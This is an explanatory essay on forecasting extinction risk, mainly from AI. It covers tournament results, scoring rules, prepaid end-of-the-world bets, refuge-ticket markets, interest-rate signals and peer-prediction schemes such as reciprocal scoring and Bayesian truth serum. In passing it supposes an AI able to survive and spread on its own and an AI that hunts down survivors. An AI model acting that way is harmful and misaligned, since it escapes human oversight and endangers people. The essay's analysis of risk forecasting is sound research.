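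The experts' figures were also more consistent over time. A constant 5% risk per decade adds up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century, which is what they said. The non-experts' 13% per decade would add up to 75%, but they said 42%. (Averages need not compound exactly, and a forecaster may expect the risk to fall.)

The experts scored better on nuclear war because no war happened. Tetlock and his coauthors calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average penalty of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the annual risk was negligible or as high as 5%. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 25 years.

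### What ten years of survival would prove

Extinction forecasts are even harder to check by waiting. Suppose the only two possibilities are that the chance of extinction from AI between 2022 and 2100 is 3%, as the XPT's AI experts estimated, or 0.38%, as the superforecasters did. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving the first ten of the 78 years is

0.97^(10/78) ≈ 0.9961 under the higher estimate
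0.9962^(10/78) ≈ 0.9995 under the lower one

Dividing the second by the first gives 1.0034, so ten years without extinction would raise the odds in favor of the lower estimate by about 0.3%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would end up 50.09% confident in the lower one. At these rates, the odds would take about 2,000 years to double.

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates and periods.

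| Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Humanity survives until | Increase in odds of the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% by 2100 | 0.38% by 2100 | 2100 | 2.7% |
| 0.02% by 2030 (XPT AI experts) | 0.0001% by 2030 (XPT superforecasters) | 2030 | 0.02% |
| 10% within ten years (roughly Hubinger's) | 0.05% within ten years | 2036 | 11% |

The second row uses the groups' estimates for 2030 instead of assuming a constant risk. Both groups expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030, so survival until then would be even less informative. A decade without a catastrophe would do little to discredit even Hubinger's much higher estimate.

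We would learn more from a disaster that left survivors. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%, so a catastrophe would favor the experts' estimate by nearly six to one.

### What errors about AI progress imply

Superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but their own conditional forecasts suggest that they underestimated its danger by a smaller factor. In the survey after the XPT, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. Even if they became certain it would arrive by then, their estimate would still be below the 2% that AI experts gave without that assumption.

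They were far from certain. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070. Yet putting the superforecasters' own forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's model, which bases its dates partly on the cost of computing and how fast spending on it grows, gave about 35%. Suppose 35% was right, and treat transformative AI and artificial general intelligence as the same thing. If extinction has a 1% chance when such AI arrives by 2070, an overall estimate of 0.225% implies a chance of about 0.195% when it doesn't. The corrected estimate is then

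0.35 × 1% + 0.65 × 0.195% ≈ 0.48%

This is about twice the original. The calculation is rough because it treats medians as if they came from one person, but the gap between the groups was much larger than a factor of two.

The correction also assumes that the superforecasters were right about what would happen once such AI existed, which no benchmark has tested. If they doubted both rapid AI progress and extinction because the world usually changes slowly, they may have been wrong about both for the same reason, and their failure to foresee AI's progress is a reason to distrust the 1% as well. But presuming slow change also helped superforecasters get closer than experts to the truth about hydrogen and carbon capture, so it would be wrong to discard every forecast that relies on that presumption.

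Being right about AI's abilities doesn't make someone right about its dangers. In FRI's 2023 project, the skeptics, who were less worried about AI, thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by 2030. The skeptics were closer to the truth about AI's progress in mathematics.

Faster progress matters most for estimates with a deadline. If dangerous AI is likely to arrive in 2035 instead of 2060, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2050 should rise, even if they think the technology is no more dangerous than before. Earlier arrival also leaves less time to make AI safe, though visible progress can prompt governments to act sooner.

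### The questions due in 2030

More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, including:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists
- whether anyone has publicly revealed an advanced AI system that meets the tournament's definition
- how much the largest AI experiment spends on computing, a question listed in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*
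- US spending on computer research and development, and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services
- labor force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries
- global surface temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured from the air
- how many international public health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people
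- whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties.

An answer can distinguish between the groups only if they gave it different probabilities. Both expected about two of the health emergencies, so the actual number won't favor either group. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, the odds will shift toward the superforecasters by only about 9%.

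The questions about employment and GDP may be more useful than further benchmarks, because much of the disagreement concerns AI's effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) will also be able to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction from those who don't. LEAP offers an earlier check on how people respond to evidence. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round, about a year after members first answered it.

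## Can scores and bets reward honesty about an event nobody could collect on?

The XPT questions due in 2030 will let organizers reward accurate eight-year forecasts. Paying people for honest forecasts of extinction by 2100 is much harder. The money would come too late to matter to most forecasters, and if humanity did die out, nobody would be left to pay or collect it.

### Late payment and no payment

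A promise of $1,000 in 2100 was worth about $22 to a participant in the 2022 tournament who could earn 5% a year above inflation elsewhere. A rich enough organizer could compensate for this by making the prize 45 times larger and letting heirs collect it.

A larger prize doesn't solve the other problem. The expected Brier penalty for believing *p* and reporting *q* has one term for the case in which extinction happens and one for the case in which it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about penalties they could live to suffer can ignore the first, which leaves

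(1 − *p*)*q*²

This is lowest when *q* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The logarithmic rule fails in the same way. Both rules are proper if somebody survives to apply them, but for extinction they give every forecaster a reason to say it can't happen.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considered whether superforecasters in the XPT gave lower estimates because nobody could collect on extinction. He doubted it, partly because the tournament paid forecasters for other things and partly because little money is at stake when probabilities are low. Suppose each full point of Brier penalty cost a forecaster $1,000 in 2100. Someone who believed 3% but said zero would save 90 cents, worth about 2 cents in 2022. Alexander also mentioned reputation, which is harder to dismiss because colleagues can react to a forecast as soon as they see it.

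### Scoring small probabilities

Scoring rules can still work for rare disasters that leave survivors, but the choice of rule matters more than for ordinary questions. The table shows how much a forecaster should expect to lose by reporting a probability other than the true one.

| True probability | Report | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
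| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |

The Brier rule penalizes these two errors equally, although the first understates a danger tenfold and the second hardly matters. The logarithmic rule penalizes the first about 87 times as heavily as the second, which is one reason Karger and colleagues recommended it for existential risk. They also liked how it handles false certainty. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, whereas the Brier penalty is small enough to recover from.

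No prize fund can charge an infinite penalty, so organizers have to set a lowest allowed answer, which hides differences below it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. If the lowest allowed answer had been 0.01%, the superforecasters' median would have been recorded as 0.01%, and the experts' would have been only twice as high.

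Large penalties also let one surprise dominate a forecaster's record. A forecaster who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance loses 13.8 points if it happens, about as much as they would lose by answering 50% to 20 questions. A cautious person might say 0.1% just to avoid that, so the rule that discourages careless underestimates also encourages overestimates.

Even under the logarithmic rule, it takes many questions to detect an error. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.1% for each will outscore one who correctly said 1%.

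### Paying the pessimist first

A bet can avoid the problem of collecting after extinction if the optimist pays in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of one such bet. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth."

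Suppose first that interest rates are zero and the pessimist has no other way to get money early. A pessimist who believes the chance of extinction is *p* breaks even on $100 by promising to repay

$100 / (1 − *p*)

At 10% that is $111, and at the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% it is $100.38. The 38 cents would be very hard to detect in practice. A lender who saw a 1% chance that the borrower would survive but not repay would add $1.01, and ten weeks' interest on $100 at 2% a year is also about 38 cents.

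Interest rates cause a deeper problem. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 4% above inflation, he would owe about $167 after 13 years instead of $200. He would repay neither if the world ended, so the bank loan would be better whether he thought the chance of that was 1% or 99%. Spending $100 of savings would also be better if the savings earned less than 5.5%. Caplan's side of the bet doesn't depend on the risk either, because his other investments would be just as worthless after extinction. He called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The terms therefore mostly reflect the rates at which each side could invest or borrow elsewhere.

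Pessimists might still accept poor terms to show that they are serious or to get attention for their cause. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 19% a year or more. Caplan thinks AI pessimists should obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, but he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so.

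That objection is strong only against extreme pessimists. A 90% chance of extinction within ten years is a risk of about 21% a year, so a loan at 8% would be a bargain. But a 10% chance over the same period is only about 1% a year, which lowers the effective rate on an 8% loan only to about 7%, and the borrower still has a 90% chance of having to repay it. Borrowers who want to prevent the catastrophe also have a reason to keep some money for later.

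### Markets and shelter tickets

An ordinary prediction market can't estimate the chance of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays in every case where its owner could use the money, so a trader would value it like any other safe promise of a dollar. Organizers sometimes avoid the problem by asking only about worlds with survivors. The rules of Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* cancel the market if humanity is extinct, so its prices can show why traders think humanity would survive, but not how likely they think survival is.

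The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading tickets to a refuge, because they would stay valuable until just before a catastrophe. In his Overcoming Bias post *Refuge Markets*, he imagined a mine stocked with food and power, where 40 hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technical experts and 30 amateurs could survive. People would buy and sell tickets for the amateurs' places on future dates. A ticket holder could profit without living through a disaster by selling the ticket once other people became more worried.

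The price of a ticket would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. Hanson had suggested pairing each refuge with a resort that had similar living conditions but offered little protection. To correct for interest rates and wealth, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, proposed letting people trade refuge tickets for resort tickets. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the danger. Hanson suggested selling extra, lower-priority tickets in case some holders did not arrive in time.

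The ratio still wouldn't give a probability directly. Let *c* be the value of an ordinary stay, *d* the chance that the refuge saves the guest's life, and *V* the value the guest puts on being saved. Then

refuge price / resort price = 1 + *dV*/*c*

If a resort stay is worth $500 and a refuge ticket trades for three resort tickets, the refuge ticket is worth $1,000 more than a stay. That difference is *dV*, the probability of catastrophe (*d*) multiplied by the value the buyer places on surviving it (*V*). A buyer who values survival at $10 million must think *d* is 0.01%, while one who values life in a ruined world at only $100,000 must think it is 1%. The price therefore depends on both the probability and the buyer's values, as a forecaster's estimate may.

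Hanson's tickets would be more useful for comparing policies. Suppose the tickets trade at two to one when they are valid only if governments start a geoengineering program, and at three to one when they are valid only if governments do not. If traders value survival equally in both cases, they think the danger is half as large with the program, however much they value survival. But governments might start the program only after the climate had become more dangerous, which could make a helpful program look harmful.

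Shelters also don't protect against every kind of extinction. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that tickets matter only if people have time to reach a shelter and others still honor them. An AI that hunted down survivors would make the tickets worthless. The post suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they know more, though this would reward people for predicting later opinions.

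Another objection applies even when the tickets work. According to *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, people who overestimate an extreme risk gradually lose money, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Suppose a survivable catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, and a trader sells insurance against it at half the fair price. The trader has a 61% chance of making money for 50 years in a row. Over a normal career, a trader could therefore be more likely to profit from underestimating the risk than to lose money.

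### Reading the risk from interest rates

A pessimist who takes a prepaid bet is borrowing, so widespread pessimism might show up in the much larger market for ordinary loans. People who expected to die soon would have less reason to save, and people who expected to be rich would too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that either belief would raise real interest rates. The simplest version of their argument uses the Ramsey rule:

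*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Extinction risk raises *ρ* by roughly its annual probability. For each estimate, the table shows how much real interest rates would rise if every investor adopted it and thought the risk was constant.

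| Estimate of extinction from AI | Rise in real interest rates |
|---|---|
| 10% within ten years (roughly Hubinger's) | 1.05 percentage points |
| 3% by 2100 (XPT AI experts) | 0.04 points |
| 0.38% by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 0.005 points |

Ordinary market movements would hide the last two. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reported that the yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.10 percentage points in one day in October. So interest rates can't settle the dispute between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

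Real interest rates are more informative about explosive growth. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin still thought that investors did not expect such growth soon (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range.

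Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to these beliefs. By August, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) linked this to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments.

Even a large rise caused by beliefs about AI wouldn't show whether investors were hopeful or afraid. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) showed that "doom" and "bliss" have the same effect on asset prices in their model, because extra money has no value to people who are dead or who already have everything money can buy.

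*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.10 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points.

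The second explanation is hard to believe on its own. If the effects lasted and added up, 30 releases would have cut investors' estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by 2.9 percentage points. Their estimate would have had to start at least that high, which is roughly a one-in-four chance per decade. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that good news about AI may make government debt safer or shift wealth toward people who save more.

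Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), also casts doubt on the argument that low interest rates show investors don't expect explosive growth. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In a different model by Maresca, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expectations of AI push rates up. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but the strength of that evidence depends on which model is right.

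### Smaller disasters and early warnings

Bets work better on events that the bettors would survive. Pietruska, in *Catastrophe markets*, describes people trading on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States before 2027, among many other disasters. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets on close calls, such as nuclear accidents or a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon. These happen often enough for both optimists and pessimists to lose money when they are wrong. Regulators may object to some of these markets. PYMNTS's *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets* (2026) reported a US proposal in June to crack down on bets about war and terrorism.

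To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from close calls, forecasters must know how often a close call becomes a catastrophe. They can calculate this for meteors using geometry: if large meteors cross the area within the Moon's distance at random, about one in 3,600 will hit the Earth, ignoring the pull of gravity. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how often a laboratory accident would become an extinction-level pandemic.

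Forecasters can also extrapolate from smaller disasters of the same kind. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) notes that the severity of many disasters seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). Suppose traders give a 10% chance to a war that kills at least a million people in the next decade. A war that killed all eight billion people would be 8,000 times as deadly. If *α* is 0.5, the chance of such a war is about 0.11%, but if *α* is 1, it is about 0.001%. Forecasters must estimate *α* from past wars and assume that it holds for wars far larger than any in history.

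Bets about AI have mostly been on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it would not. At these stakes, both sides should accept if MacAskill's side thinks the chance is above 20% and Moll's thinks it is below that, ignoring that money may be worth less to people in a much richer world.

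But rapid growth doesn't measure danger. Participants in the 2023 project on AI disagreed about whether such growth would be a good or a bad sign. A bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky has the same limitation. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad.

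Karger and colleagues suggested using clusters of early warning signs, chosen so that each is closely related to the long-run risk but not to the others. A cluster is less likely than a single sign to mislead by accident. Experts must still judge how closely each sign is related to a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Exaggeration and sincere error

Stakes can discourage strategic reports if they are large compared with what the forecaster hopes to gain. Someone who believes extinction has a 1% chance but takes a prepaid $100 bet at odds that would be fair if the chance were 10% can expect to lose $10, at zero interest. An advocate who hopes to influence a law would consider $10 a small price for the publicity. Traders in bonds or refuge tickets have less reason to exaggerate, because they usually trade anonymously and can't do much to move the price. Proxy bets can make it expensive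 to exaggerate about the proxy, but not about extinction itself.

None of these devices gives people a reason to doubt what they sincerely believe. Someone whose fear or hope has changed their estimate will gladly bet on it. Markets can reduce such people's influence on prices by taking their money, and repeated scores can show them that they are wrong, but both corrections require events that happen often. They can work for hurricanes and perhaps for some signs of progress in AI, but not for extinction.

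Motivated belief can also affect how much danger forecasters infer from a warning sign, even when bets have made their forecasts of the sign itself honest. A well-designed market could have led the two groups in the 2023 project to agree on the chance that evaluators would find AI able to survive and spread on its own. The groups would still have disagreed about how much danger such a finding implied, and betting on the finding would give neither a financial reason to reconsider.

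## Can forecasters be paid for predicting each other?

Nobody can pay a forecaster after humanity has died out, but an organizer can find out within days what other forecasters think. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes described a contest in which a newspaper prints a hundred photographs of faces and gives a prize to the reader whose choice of the prettiest comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win will ignore their own taste and guess what the others will pick. Researchers have since designed several schemes that pay for such guesses, hoping to learn what people really believe.

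### Two teams and two medians

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the scheme that the XPT later used for its long-range questions. An organizer takes four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records of accuracy.
2. Split them at random into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Ask each forecaster to research the question, discuss it with their own team and predict the other team's median forecast.
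4. Pay each forecaster more the closer they come to that median.

If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict that team's answers is to look for the truth themselves.

Forecasters who are paid for predicting each other might all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They can't see one another's answers, and they win a large prize only if all three match. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them can gain by changing their own. Game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, and the prize alone gives the forecasters no reason to prefer the accurate one.

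The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always does the modeling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does (though not necessarily who), and everyone believes that people who do the modeling will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too, which they will do if the prize is large enough.

This argument relies on a prize that is lost if a single forecast doesn't match. In the version for real tournaments, the target is the other team's median, which one diligent person can't change. If 11 of the 12 people on each team say 100 million and one says 500 million, both medians are 100 million and the lazy majority wins. For the scheme to work, forecasters must therefore expect most of the other team to work hard. To encourage this, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions,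 and giving prizes for good explanations.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team may not have, such as an article in an obscure language. If each opponent has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). But whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen, in which paying people to agree elicits their common knowledge (what everyone knows that everyone else knows), which does not include a forecaster's private doubts.

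### Testing the scheme

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions in early June 2021 about conditions on June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for coming closest to the actual outcomes, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions. The third group could win $100 only by lottery.

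The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the average error of the lottery group. More negative scores are better. (The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raised its average.)

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
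| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both paid groups beat the lottery group, and their best guesses were about equally accurate. Paying for outcomes worked slightly better when the researchers also scored the high and low estimates that participants gave for each quantity.

This is good evidence that paying people to predict others can produce careful work, but weaker evidence about cases where beliefs conflict. The instructions told the second group that superforecasters were very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Participants seem to have followed that advice. Their median forecast for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 122,000, closer to the 118,000 from the group paid for matching outcomes than to the 75,000 from the superforecasters they were supposed to predict. Most participants probably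 had no separate idea of what superforecasters thought, so they had little reason to report anything but their own beliefs, whereas people who forecast extinction often know quite well what the other side thinks.

The second study used two separate teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. In the summer of 2020, they spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also estimated the deaths if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two policy packages. Because the questions specified immediate adoption, forecasters didn't have to treat a mask mandate as a sign that the pandemic was getting worse.

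The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But their estimates of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, and about 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. The forecasters' payments depended only on the other team's estimates, so they lost no money when the pandemic was worse than both teams expected.

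The policy rankings may have been better than the totals. Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams thought would save more lives than any other single policy.

In an anonymous survey afterward, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, with an average difference of 15%. Four of the 19 had adjusted their answers because they thought the other team might be biased.

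### When one team expects the other to be biased

Such adjustments could be much larger for extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, and the prize for predicting that median is $100 minus $1 for each squared percentage point of error. They would expect to earn $84 by answering 5% and $100 by answering 1%. If they instead think there is an 80% chance that the median will be 1% and a 20% chance that it will be 5%, their best answer is the weighted average, 1.8%. Their own belief affects their best answer only if it changes what they expect the other team to say.

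Many forecasters also want to be right for its own sake, and Karger and colleagues include this in a formal model. Let *b* be a forecaster's own belief and *m* the average forecast they expect from others. If they give weight *t* to the truth and weight *r* to the prize, their best report is

(*tb* + *rm*)/(*t* + *r*)

In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so the forecaster's belief *b* equals the average *m* they expect, and they report their belief. If they instead believe 5% but expect an average of 1%, they will report 3% when they weight the two goals equally, and 1.4% when the prize matters nine times as much to them as the truth. An organizer who offers a larger prize to make people work harder may therefore get less honest answers.

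The scheme also fails to correct a bias that everyone shares. Suppose dread has raised both teams' estimates from 1% to 5%. Both medians will be 5%, and everyone will collect $100. Someone who notices the bias and lowers their own estimate to 1% will lose $16. Splitting one community into teams at random makes a shared bias more likely, because each half will tend to have the biases of the whole.

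Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters won't expect the other team to be biased if its members have excellent records. That is reasonable for elections but less so for extinction, since forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's short-range questions was unrelated to their views of long-range risk. Superforecasters can also share an error, as they did about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who thought the probability was 50%, but knew how skeptical superforecasters were, would have earned more by saying about 2%.

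Organizers could instead build teams from opposing schools of thought. Karger and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and coauthors, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. This approach rewards people for understanding their opponents, which is useful, but not for revealing their own beliefs.

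Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for comparing policies. If both teams overestimate every risk fivefold, they might say a safety law would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 2.5%, when the true figures are 1% and 0.5%. They would be wrong about both probabilities but right that the law halves the risk. But the comparison fails if the bias depends on the policy, and people who think a policy is morally right tend to believe it works.

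### Bayesian truth serum

Another approach is to ask each person for their own answer and also for a prediction of everyone else's. Drazen Prelec proposed a way to score both in 2004, which he called Bayesian truth serum. Suppose a respondent gives answer *k* and predicts that a share *yⱼ* of respondents will give each answer *j*. The actual shares are *xⱼ*, and *gₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. With a positive constant *c*, the respondent's score is

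ln(*xₖ*/*gₖ*) + *c* Σ *xⱼ* ln(*yⱼ*/*xⱼ*)

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero when they are exactly right.

Honest answers can score better under this rule because people can reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a large panel must say whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. Before taking their own opinion into account, everyone thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the panel believe the answer is yes. Someone who believes yes should then raise the chance of a 60% share to 75%, and predict that half the panel will say yes. Someone who believes no should lower that chance to one in three, and predict that a third of the panel will say yes. If everyone answers honestly, the first term of the score is as follows.

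| Share of panel who say yes | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

People expect a higher average score for telling the truth, whichever answer they believe. A person who believes yes expects 0.11 for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no, while a person who believes no expects 0.05 for answering no and −0.28 for answering yes.

The calculation requires a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities for how opinion might be divided and changes them only in response to their own opinion. This assumption is doubtful when forecasters belong to different communities. Suppose a skeptic works among worried researchers and is certain that 60% of the panel will say yes, while the rest of the panel is still unsure. The skeptic expects to score 0.34 for saying yes and −0.34 for saying no, and so expects to do better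 by lying. Publishing earlier surveys can cause a different problem. If everyone already knows that exactly 40% will say yes, both answers will be exactly as common as predicted and score zero, so the rule doesn't reward honesty.

Karger and colleagues mention evidence that truth serum has improved honesty in online surveys. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes for small crowds without common priors. Prelec and others have also combined opinions by comparing actual answers with predicted ones, in the "surprisingly popular" method. Even when truth serum works perfectly, it doesn't correct motivated beliefs.

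### Choice matching and self-resolving markets

In choice matching, which Prelec developed with Jakša Cvitanić and others, forecasters also give an answer and a prediction, but the reward is simpler. Part of each forecaster's pay depends on how well they predict the panel's answers. The rest depends on how well others who gave the same answer predict the panel's answers. A forecaster's answer therefore determines which other people's predictions affect their pay.

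In the example above, people who believe yes predict a 50% share and people who believe no predict 33%. A person who believes yes thinks 50% is the better prediction, so they want to be in the group that made it, which they can join only by answering honestly. With a squared penalty, they expect that group to lose 0.030 and the other group to lose 0.058.

This also assumes a common prior, so that people with the same opinion make the same prediction of others' answers and believe it is the best available. The XPT gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. A worried forecaster who knew this would expect skeptics to predict the panel better, and could earn more by answering as a skeptic.

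Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed self-resolving prediction markets, in which forecasters take turns stating a probability after seeing all the earlier ones. After each turn, the market has some chance of closing. The organizer treats the last forecast as if it were the outcome and pays most of the earlier forecasters by how close they came to it. If the last forecast is *z*, an earlier forecast of *q* earns a score of

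*z* ln *q* + (1 − *z*) ln(1 − *q*)

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so they should know more than anyone before them. If they know everything an earlier forecaster knew, and both started from the same assumptions, the earlier forecaster's best guess at the last forecaster's estimate is their own current estimate. An honest forecast therefore earns the best expected score.

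This argument also depends on a common prior. Without one, a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% but expects the market to close at 1%, because skeptics will dismiss their reasons, does best to report 1%. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 project on AI were in a similar position, since their estimates were still far apart after weeks of debate. In a self-resolving market, their payments would depend heavily on which side happened to forecast last.

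### Who predicted others well in the XPT

The XPT kept people's own estimates separate from their predictions of others' estimates, so nobody had to misstate a belief to win money. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) considers the tournament's forecasts the best available, partly because participants had incentives to do well. Those incentives apply less to their own estimates of extinction by 2100, because no prize depended on whether those were honest or accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, the tournament mostly asked people with good records for their honest impressions.

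The separate predictions let the organizers measure intersubjective accuracy, or how well each participant predicted other people's forecasts. Participants who did this well gave much lower probabilities of extinction than those who did it badly.

| Group | Most accurate fifth at predicting others | Least accurate fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the same pattern for risks from all sources. Estimates varied widely within each group. Among the experts, the least accurate fifth gave a probability 29 times that of the most accurate fifth. The most accurate experts gave a probability less than three times that of the most accurate superforecasters.

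One possible conclusion is that good judges nearly agree and that bad judges produce most of the alarm. Someone who mispredicts their colleagues' answers after months of discussion may have listened poorly or read only one side, and either could also make their own estimate of extinction risk less accurate.

But some of the pattern would appear even if everyone were an equally good judge of extinction. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose three participants put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 30%, and the median they must predict is 1%. Each guesses a figure halfway between their own estimate and the true median:

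| Own estimate | Prediction of the median | Squared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 30% | 15.5% | 210 |

The most worried participant has by far the worst score, although all three projected their views to the same degree. The measure penalizes high estimates more because most participants gave low ones, and nobody can be more than one percentage point below a median of 1%. Scoring by ratios instead of percentage points would make the penalties more even, but people with unusual views would still do worse than people near the median, even though an unusual estimate, such as the 30% one, could be correct.

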